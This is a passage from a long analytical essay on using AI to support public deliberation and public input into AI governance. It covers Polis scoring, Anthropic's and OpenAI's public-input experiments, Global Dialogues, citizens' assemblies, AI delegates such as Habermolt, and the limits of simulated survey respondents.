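This answers the charge that the machine forces people to agree. In the experiments, members reported no change of view in 60% of discussions. But the procedure always produces a winning statement, and members can rank the four drafts but can't refuse them all. In the licensing example, B would win even if all five members thought it useless. Organisers could add "we do not agree" to the ballot and publish how strongly members endorsed the winner. They would also need to say beforehand what happens if people reject the final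 text, because a right to refuse means little if a ministry can still announce that "the public agreed".

### The case for mass politics

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly, to citizens' assemblies as well as to the machine. They argue that both treat politics as collecting individual opinions, and so leave out the parties, trade unions and social movements through which people without much power can win anything. In their view, better software makes this "depoliticisation" worse, because organisers worry about translation and speed instead of asking whose interests conflict. It also gives more influence to the few companies that own the technology, which can use such projects to look democratic.

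They observed a 2023 European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds, where organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles for an online session. The goggles added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for older and less technical people to join in. The panel's final recommendations were very friendly to business.

One panel is weak evidence about a different technology, but the worry about power seems right. Suppose workers want an AI company to slow down and its investors don't. A balanced statement won't give the workers more bargaining power, whereas a union might. However, AI mediation and mass politics needn't compete. The 2026 paper suggests that a political party could use a mediator to write its platform, and a union with 50,000 members has the same difficulty finding out what they all want. The objection is strongest when a government uses mediated groups of individuals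 in place of organisations that can oppose it.

### Several statements instead of one

If one statement can't represent everyone fairly, a system can produce several. Research on "generative social choice" by Fish and colleagues combines language models with voting theory to choose a short list of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. Roughly, if 100 people get five statements, any 20 who share a view should have one that represents it.

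Fish and colleagues proved that their method can guarantee this kind of representation. The Habermas Machine has no equivalent guarantee, since its minority weights are averages from experiments. But a mathematical proof can't ensure that a language model writes the right statements or correctly predicts who will like them, so the guarantee is only as good as the model. A list also leaves the hardest step to somebody else. It would show a legislator that 60 people want licences and 40 don't, without suggesting anything that both sides could live with. (Polis, an older tool for mapping public opinion, highlights points of agreement as well as points of division.)

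Zaghouani proposes a successor that would keep the single statement but make it easier to challenge. Each draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any conflict that remained. Software would link every clause to the opinions behind it, then test each link by removing an opinion and regenerating the text. If a clause about inspections disappears when one member's opinion is removed, that opinion probably influenced it. Members could dispute any clause that misrepresented them, and people would have to approve the final text.

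This design addresses several of the critics' complaints, but members still don't talk to each other directly. Tracing clauses to individuals could also make them less candid, which would undo one of the benefits of talking to the machine in private. Zaghouani has not tested the design, but estimates that a 750-person trial, including a comparison with human mediators, would cost $11,000 to $15,000.

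## Asking the public how AI should be governed

Nobody had promised to act on the statements that the Habermas Machine's groups wrote. When an AI company consults the public about its own models, the answers should have a better chance of changing something, because the company writes the rules those models follow.

In 2023 OpenAI's programme Democratic Inputs to AI funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for such a consultation. Their results ranged from mathematical guarantees of representation to ways of turning people's beliefs into material for training a model, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. The teams also found that opinions could change from day to day, and that it was hard to reach people across digital and cultural divides.

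OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, asked people which questions AI assistants should refuse to answer. Every session included a few people who thought any such restriction was wrong, and they strongly disliked the results of majority voting. Three of the program's teams therefore designed their methods to find policies with strong support in opposing camps.

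The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. The programme does not seem to have produced any particular rule, but OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team, which resumed the work in 2025.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is a website for finding agreement between opposing camps in large consultations. People vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but they can't reply to each other.

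The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two dimensions along which voters differ most, and places everyone on a map. K-means clustering then puts a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. As with Community Notes, nobody labels the voters as left or right in advance.

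Polis then gives each statement a score for "group-aware consensus". Within each group it calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and it multiplies the results across the groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. Three agreements from three votes count as 4/5, for example, rather than as complete agreement.

Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 50 people, and everyone votes on three statements.

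| Statement | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 50 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 110 of 150 | 0.79 × 0.60 = 0.47 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 110 of 150 | 0.70 × 0.79 = 0.55 |
| C | 95 | 15 | 110 of 150 | 0.94 × 0.31 = 0.29 |

A simple count would rank all three equally. The score gives each group the same weight, whatever its size. It ranks B first because B has solid support in both groups, and C last because most of the smaller group rejects it.

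Scoring this way protects only the groups that the software detects. If 5% of participants object strongly to one statement but otherwise vote like everyone else, they will be placed in a larger group and barely affect the score. The score also depends on the number of groups. Agreement of 85% in every group gives a score of about 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four, so comparing scores from different consultations is risky.

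### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and the training then makes similar answers more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution with the public, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes.

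The participants were 1,002 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. It asked participants what rules an AI chatbot should follow and gave them 21 example statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no way of doing that. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it shows how a technical judgement can settle a political question before anyone votes on it. (Today's AI agents can send emails.)

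Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723. A statement could reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed with it, or if everyone in one group and 72% of the other did.

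*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Votes decided the outcome, but a statement needed much more than majority support, since one with 60% support in both groups would have scored only 0.36. The criticism applies better to people whose objections didn't correspond to either group.

The team merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions ("Choose the response that is most respectful") and trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public constitution or Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked,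 it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These results suggest that public input needn't make a model worse. They don't show that the model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so their votes didn't establish what the model should do when two principles conflicted.

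The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to the company's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, its public input work led to one new principle, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. But the exercise didn't become a regular procedure. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with help from the model and some outside experts, according to Landemore.

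### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions the company's pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI then published a larger exercise, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. For this exercise, about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed possible chatbot answers. Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

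Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four answers to each and explained their choices, but didn't comment on the Model Spec itself. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably compared the rankings one pair of answers at a time, in which case random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

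The team tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and tested whether rankings based on that wording matched people's choices more closely. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher's version was slower but caught things the automated one missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

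OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that models may write political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support, they refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people because it could enable large-scale targeting of individuals. They also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported, until the company had done more research and product work.

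A consultation can only change rules that people disagree with, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether this one affected the Model Spec, even if it sounds like an endorsement. Where people did disagree, the best-documented change is a clarification, and OpenAI rejected or postponed two popular substantive changes.

The refusals may still have been right. Participants judged each answer in isolation, and someone who would like a speech written for people like them may not have pictured a campaign sending out a million different versions. But OpenAI didn't put that argument to the participants or show them the final wording of the proposals. It could have done both fairly easily, since 685 of them came back for a later study.

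*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn the manager about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype, though some also wanted it to stay neutral and not scold.

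Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to some of the prompts. The answer that fitted the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore describe the views of the crowd as a whole better than those of any one person in it. OpenAI released the data as a research tool and stressed that the criteria were the participants' views, not its own. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

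### Global Dialogues

*Global Dialogues* describes the Collective Intelligence Project's own regular consultation, to which AI companies, governments and charities can submit questions. The project recruits people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and holds sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on a discussion platform called Remesh. Participants answer questions in their own words and vote on other people's answers. AI helps with translation and facilitation, and software searches for answers that appeal to different groups.

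The project held six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. In the sixth, described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, more than 1,000 people answered questions about AI agents. Around eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, such as handling money, even if this makes them slower. Among people who used AI every day at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake.

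The eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how the world should share the wealth that AI creates. Given a choice between a society with guaranteed jobs and one with a guaranteed income, 52% chose jobs and 39% chose income, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Forty-six percent thought the benefits should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs.

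Two other answers from that round are hard to reconcile. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash paid directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, which fits with 56% saying they distrusted their government. A politician could cite the survey in support of either policy by quoting only one of the two questions.

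Figures from different rounds can also conflict. The report on agents says that 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, and calls this finding steady across rounds. The project's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for a similar statement about local representatives. The wording may explain the gap, but the gap is large for a finding that newspapers often quote. The sample also calls for caution, because 67% of people in the eighth round were under 35. The project says that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll.

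According to the annual review, Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results in 2025 to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The round on agents also contributed to a forum in which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. A related tool called Weval turns public priorities into tests for AI models. For one set of tests, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI, which produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria.

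The Collective Intelligence Project says that Weval's tests influenced how companies tuned and released their models, but it doesn't give an example of a model or release that they changed. For now, the evidence is mostly the project's own claim, though such influence is hard for outsiders to see and companies may not want to discuss it.

### The 2026 campaigns for formal standing

By 2026 some campaigners wanted to oblige official bodies to hear from the public. A coalition called the Citizens' Track sent a submission ahead of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held that July. Its plan, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, is for communities around the world to hold assemblies on AI and for global bodies to create "docking points", places in their procedures for hearing and responding to the assemblies' conclusions. The coalition also wants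 funders to pay for local assemblies and for the organisations that would link them to international talks.

The campaign doesn't seem to have secured a formal channel for its input at the first meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI. Its next big opportunity is the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. The plan relies mainly on people meeting each other, with no particular role for AI.

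Landemore gives AI a much larger role. In August she proposed a global consultation in three stages, starting on the chatbots people already use (ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February). AI systems would ask people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and within months would produce a draft "constitution" for AI that marks regional differences. People would then discuss the draft online in groups with AI facilitators. Finally, national citizens' assemblies and a global one could approve, amend or replace the draft.

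The first stage looks technically possible. Landemore notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But she also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's. Such a model might shift a billion answers towards its own values as it summarised them. Landemore proposes using several models, recording where they disagree, and letting the slower human stages correct the result. Much of the first draft might still survive, because later assemblies would be editing a text that AI companies' models had written.

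Her next proposal was about the speed of AI development. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said publicly that the race should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, ask why it continued anyway. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

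Suppose, to use invented numbers, that slowing down is worth 4 to a company if its rival also slows down and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 3 either way. A company that is 70% sure its rival will slow down expects 2.8 from slowing down, so it will race. It should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure.

Landemore and Tang conclude that AI companies need assurance about what their rivals are doing more than they need coercion. Outside evaluators could check each company, but if a company hires its own evaluators and writes the standards, its rivals have little reason to trust the reports. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, that both sides could believe.

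Whether an assembly can solve the problem by assurance alone depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, because the winner gains a decisive lead, then a company does better by racing however much it trusts the other. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance isn't enough. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead isn't worth the risk of ruining everyone, including the leader. That is plausible if the leader believes the danger is that large, but some people in both governments evidently don't.

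An assembly also can't inspect data centres itself, so it would depend on the same evaluators for its facts. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary people are well placed to judge how much risk a society should accept, but not to diagnose an urgent technical problem. An assembly could therefore set the level of risk at which development must slow, and leave inspectors to judge whether a model has reached it. However, it would be difficult to recruit members in China without the government's involvement, and an assembly with no members there would do little to reassure Beijing.

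In October the legal publication Lawfare published *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Tang. Frazier's introduction gives a good reason for wanting more than polls, which offer only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular proposals. For instance, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slow AI down. A regulator couldn't learn from that result what the standards should be or who should write them.

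### Forty residents of Snohomish County

Some governments have consulted people about AI without much technology. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how its local government should use AI. They met over three weekends, discussed subjects from bias to the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. New America's account doesn't mention any AI tools being used to run the assembly.

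Each of the 40 members put in at least 25 hours, while a Global Dialogues session lasts an hour at most. Forty people can't represent a county very precisely, and strong personalities can sway a group that small. But the members had time to learn about the trade-offs that OpenAI's participants never saw. They were also advising a specific audience, the county government, on a subject it controls. It isn't yet clear which recommendations the county will adopt.

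The comparison suggests that a consultation's influence does not come from its use of AI. Software lets more people take part and makes their answers easier to combine, which helps a lot with a global question but hardly at all with a meeting of 40 people.

### Who chooses the questions, and who can ignore the answers

Siu (2025) complains in *Let the Public Govern AI* that small groups inside AI companies often decide the rules for their models behind closed doors. Critics suspect that companies' public consultations leave this arrangement in place while making it look more democratic.

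This charge is largely right about the questions. OpenAI picked the prompts for its study and lists this as a limitation. Participants could say which answer about politics they preferred, but not whether OpenAI should release a more powerful model next month. People have more say on Polis because they write most of the statements themselves, but Anthropic still chose the topic and moderators removed statements that didn't fit. None of the company exercises asked about the decisions that worry Landemore and Tang most, such as how fast to develop AI.

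Anthropic added a principle and OpenAI changed some wording in response to the public's answers, so it is too strong to say that companies ignore them. OpenAI also published its data, so others can check what people said, and explained why it turned down popular changes. But both companies kept the final say, and the changes they made required little sacrifice. Stronger evidence that companies listen would be a company doing something expensive because the public wanted it, such as delaying a release, but there doesn't seem to be an example so far.

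Companies have fair reasons to keep some control. They are legally responsible for their products, and a thousand people who spend an hour on a question can miss serious risks. That justifies letting companies refuse a recommendation, provided they explain why. Before its consultations in 2023 and 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project got OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute to promise to take the public's views into account. A company can keep such a promise without changing anything. That would be harder if an outside body chose the questions and the company had agreed in advance to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework of "democracy levels" that outsiders could use to judge how much power a company has handed over.

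The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to randomly selected assemblies and too little to lasting publics, which shape what people do together over many years. An assembly disbands after its last session and its members can do little if the company forgets about them, whereas a union or campaign group can press the company again the following year. This is a reason not to rely on one-off consultations. The Citizens' Track may have an advantage because it is trying to build a network of local groups that would outlast any single meeting.

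The companies' consultations lack official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which Landemore says only public authorities can provide. Governments can also ignore an assembly. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes essays on earlier projects, which warn that people often take part online without influencing decisions unless an institution commits to using their input. But a legislature could require AI companies to consult the public before changing certain rules, and to publish their reasons when they reject the advice. The companies would still make the final decision on those rules, though they could no longer choose when to consult.

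## AI systems that deliberate in people's place

A city that wanted 15 minutes from every resident on each of 100 questions a year would need 25 hours from each of them, even with an AI mediator to combine their views. Some developers therefore want AI delegates to take part in people's place. These delegates are supposed to say what their users think and vote accordingly, unlike a delegate that bargains for a company, which looks for a good deal.

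### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a website where anyone can set up such a delegate. According to *Habermolt*, the delegate first asks the user about their values in a chat and saves what seems important in a text file called its memory. It then looks through the open discussions on a schedule the user chooses and joins those where it judges that its memory contains enough information.

For each discussion, the delegate writes two to four sentences in the user's name. It is instructed not to hedge, and to say it has no clear position if the memory gives no guidance. Each delegate can read all the opinions, propose a statement for the whole group and rank everyone's proposals, but the delegates don't argue with each other. The Schulze method then picks a winner, as in the Habermas Machine. If a new proposal arrives later, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until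 the delegates next run, so a user may temporarily be voting on a text that neither they nor their delegate has read.

Users can edit their delegate's memory, opinion, ranking and proposals, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another AI model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026, 159 delegates had taken part in 140 discussions containing 2,404 opinions. The developers measured how alike the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the most alike. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from delegates that users ran on their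 own software were just as alike (0.747). The language model seems to fill gaps in the memory with its usual answer. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people willing to do them may have had more unusual views to begin with.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily an official could act on them. A single model that read all the opinions and had instructions to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements matched the delegates' opinions less well. (The judges compared statements with what the delegates had on file, so they couldn't notice if a file was wrong about its user.)

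Users are supposed to catch such errors by correcting their delegates' opinions, but only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have read the opinions. Those who complained had good reasons. One wanted AI described as "supporting" infrastructure instead of "essential", and another couldn't understand the opinion written in their name. A third objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The AI accepted the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

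Correcting a delegate changes what it will write in future, but not the opinions it has already given in other discussions. Its user has to find and fix those by hand, which takes more work the more the delegate has written.

### Testing a portrait of one person

Researchers test how well an AI system portrays someone by withholding some of the person's real answers and having the system predict them. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers also ask the same questions again later and use the person's consistency as a realistic upper benchmark for the system's accuracy.

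In the best-known test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The widely quoted original result was that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports these results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

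| Source of the prediction | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the 2024 measure, the interview simulation would now score 87%, but guessing the most common answer for everybody would score 75%. It seems fairer to measure how much of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency a simulation closes. The interview simulation closes half the gap, and adding survey answers raises this to two-thirds.

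A delegate may not need a two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Interviews worked best for subjects such as work and religion, and survey questions worked best for attitudes, so a short mixture of the two might suit a political delegate. Neither helped to predict what people did in economic games with real money, where the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. The simulations also tended to maximise their earnings more than people did, which is worrying in a delegate that has to decide what its user would give up for others.

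Results on newly designed questions were weaker. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins", AI imitations of particular people, from each person's answers to 500 questions. Across 19 studies the twins were about 75% accurate, but random answers would have scored 63%, and twins built only from demographic facts were about as accurate as those built from all the answers. The detailed information helped the twins reflect differences between people, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was still only about 0.2. A whole panel of twins estimated the average answer about as precisely as a sample of ten real people would.

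The twins did worse on politics than on social subjects, and worse for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate views. They ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. In Park and colleagues' newer simulations, the gaps by education and income shrank to under three points, so better models and richer information may fix part of the problem.

Richer information about people reduces their privacy by making them easier to single out. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested how easily someone could single out individual members of a survey panel. Four demographic facts were enough to single out 0.1% of members, eight survey answers were enough for 18%, and the two combined were enough for 90%. A delegate's memory would usually contain far more information than that.

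### Which groups AI gets wrong

A government that wants to know how rural voters would react to a policy needs to predict the views of a whole group. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a way to test whether a model can do this. The tester might tell the model that 70% of young urban American women find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and that 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must then predict how the same group's answers about bonds with AI chatbots were spread across the options. Predicting the spread matters because a model that gave everyone the majority view would leave out the minority's views.

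The test also measures whether a model is equally good for different populations, but the project's announcement doesn't say which groups fare worst. The real answers come from the project's Global Dialogues, which its research director, Zarinah Agnew, calls "ground truth". They are an unreliable standard for small groups. A round has about 1,000 participants in some 60 countries, or 17 per country on average, and a percentage from 17 people can easily be off by 24 points. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores how well the participants match the world's population, with 1 as a perfect match. The participants score above 0.97 for gender, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age.

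National surveys provide better evidence about who gets misrepresented. The Pew Research Center built digital twins of its own American panel. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith, 2026).

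Wang and colleagues found the opposite error. The models they used understated or even reversed differences in attitudes between groups, especially religious and ethnic groups. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different models and prompts, but they suggest that no standard correction would work for every simulation.

Wang and colleagues also gave models one person's earlier answers paired with another person's demographic profile. The differences between simulated groups mostly followed the profiles. A simulation can therefore pass a common check, reproducing known differences between groups, even if it reflects little about the individuals in them.

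A simulated population can match the real totals on every question and still get wrong how individuals combine their views. Suppose half of a town wants strict AI rules, half wants lower taxes, and a quarter wants both. A simulation in which nobody wants both could still match the first two figures. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far each real person's answers were from those of the nearest simulated person. In the main tests, all six models did worse than software that drew each answer at random from the real totals. This is a serious flaw for deliberation, because people with unusual combinations of views are often the ones who can see a compromise.

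*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Its system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, but it had been trained on the same families of surveys used to test it. On questions from those surveys that were held back from training, its error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for assuming that each group answers like the country as a whole.

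Without such training, results can be far worse. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol played 640 Koreans answering eight policy questions. It was off by 29 points on average and matched the direction of real group differences in 49 of 110 comparisons, about as often as chance would. Encouraging studies can also look better than they are. In the review *Missing the Margins*, fewer than half of the articles that reported results by subgroup included marginalised groups.

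### What people would think after a discussion

Even a perfect prediction of someone's present opinion would leave out what they might think after hearing other people. This objection would be much weaker if simulated people changed their minds as real ones do. Jang and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing simulations with a real deliberation from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They took 498 real respondents from the survey that the organisers had used to recruit the panel, choosing people who matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each of six models was given only these people's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and played them in debates in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

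| Stage | Real panel | Range of the six models | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29–89% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% | 45.0% | 43.0% |

Every model's simulation ended with a majority for stopping construction, although all six models stated the real outcome correctly when asked directly. The real discussion lasted three days and included experts and moderators, so the simulation was much simpler. But the simulated opinions were mostly wrong even before the discussion began.

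In simulated debates on the Korean survey questions, 35–50% of participants switched sides, but most of the change didn't depend on hearing anyone else. When the team reran the debates so that each participant saw only its own earlier remarks, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before in five of the six models.

The real panel also complicates the objection. Its total hardly moved during the discussion, so copying the answers people gave after studying the material would have predicted the result to within 0.1 points. Individuals may have switched in both directions, but this can't be checked because the organisers didn't release individual records for the later stages. Elsewhere totals have moved a lot, as they did on prisons in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly. Nobody knows in advance whether discussing a question will move the total, which is a reason to hold the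 discussion.

### A delegate or an empty chair

People can object to an AI delegate even if it represents them accurately, so consent is a separate problem from accuracy. Habermolt's users signed up, unlike the people whom a ministry might simulate. But signing up once is weak consent when the delegate chooses which discussions to join. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey on AI agents wanted agents to ask first when the stakes are high, but asking before every vote would use up the attention that delegates are meant to save.

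Supporters can reply that most people are already absent from these decisions. A busy parent who never attends a consultation has no influence on it, but would have some through an AI delegate that keeps a few of their views on file and lets them correct them. This reply is strong if the delegates are accurate enough, and the accuracy needed depends on the group.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to represent people in groups looking for consensus. They count a representative as faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person there. Taken literally, this standard is lenient in a large group, because one representative rarely changes the outcome. But many representatives making the same mistake could change it.

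Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents oppose a plan and 400 support it, but only 120 opponents and 160 supporters vote. The plan passes. If AI delegates voted on behalf of all 1,000 residents and matched the views of 75% of each side, they would cast 550 votes against the plan, and it would fail. But if they matched 85% of supporters and only 60% of opponents, overall accuracy would drop only to 70%, yet they would cast just 420 votes against the plan, and it would pass.

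Delegates can therefore be better than no input even when they are often wrong, as long as they are wrong about equally often for each side. The surveys give little reason to expect such balance. Users' corrections could make the errors more even, but not if nine in ten users never correct their delegates.

### Piloting questions, finding objections and counting votes

The safest use of simulated people is to try out questions before putting them to real respondents, who will soon expose any confusing question the simulation missed. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compared simulations of people with those people's later answers, and found the simulations most useful for designing surveys. Simulations are a poor guide to how many people to recruit, because even Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations exaggerated the effects of experiments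 by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a study planned around effects exaggerated this much could be about 24 times too small.

Officials could also use simulations to consider people who are absent from the discussion. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulates how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. If a simulated adult with weak reading skills can't follow how to appeal against an automated decision, the drafters can ask real people whether that is a problem. Jang and colleagues think this use is more promising than predicting opinion, because their simulated debaters nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. But they couldn't test whether real Koreans hold those reasons, so officials would still need to check simulated objections with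 real people.

eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns that simulated consultation could displace real consultation because it is quick and cheap. It argues that communities should be able to see, contest and correct how a model represents them, and that simulations should never replace a consultation the law requires.

Counting simulated votes is much harder to defend. *How Pew Research Center is* (Deane, 2026) explains that the center's rule is to have real people answer its surveys. The center accepts that AI may get better at imitating their answers, but says that a core point of polling is to ask them. That argument is stronger for a vote, which gives people a share in the decision as well as measuring what they think.

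Votes by delegates like Habermolt's fall in between, because a real person supplied the views and may have checked the result. A council that used them could publish separate totals for the votes that users had confirmed and the rest. If the two totals favored different outcomes, it should ask more people before deciding.

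## Unequal access to AI strategic advisers

AI strategic advisers are AI systems that forecast, plan or recommend courses of action for decision-makers. If a few companies or governments have much better advisers than everyone else, tools meant to improve collective decisions could instead help those few get their way. The same problem affects AI delegates. Even if residents have equal votes, one person's delegate could run on the best model available while a neighbour's runs on a cheap one.

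### A disadvantage that people didn't notice

Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, also secretly tested unequal agents. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two copies, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

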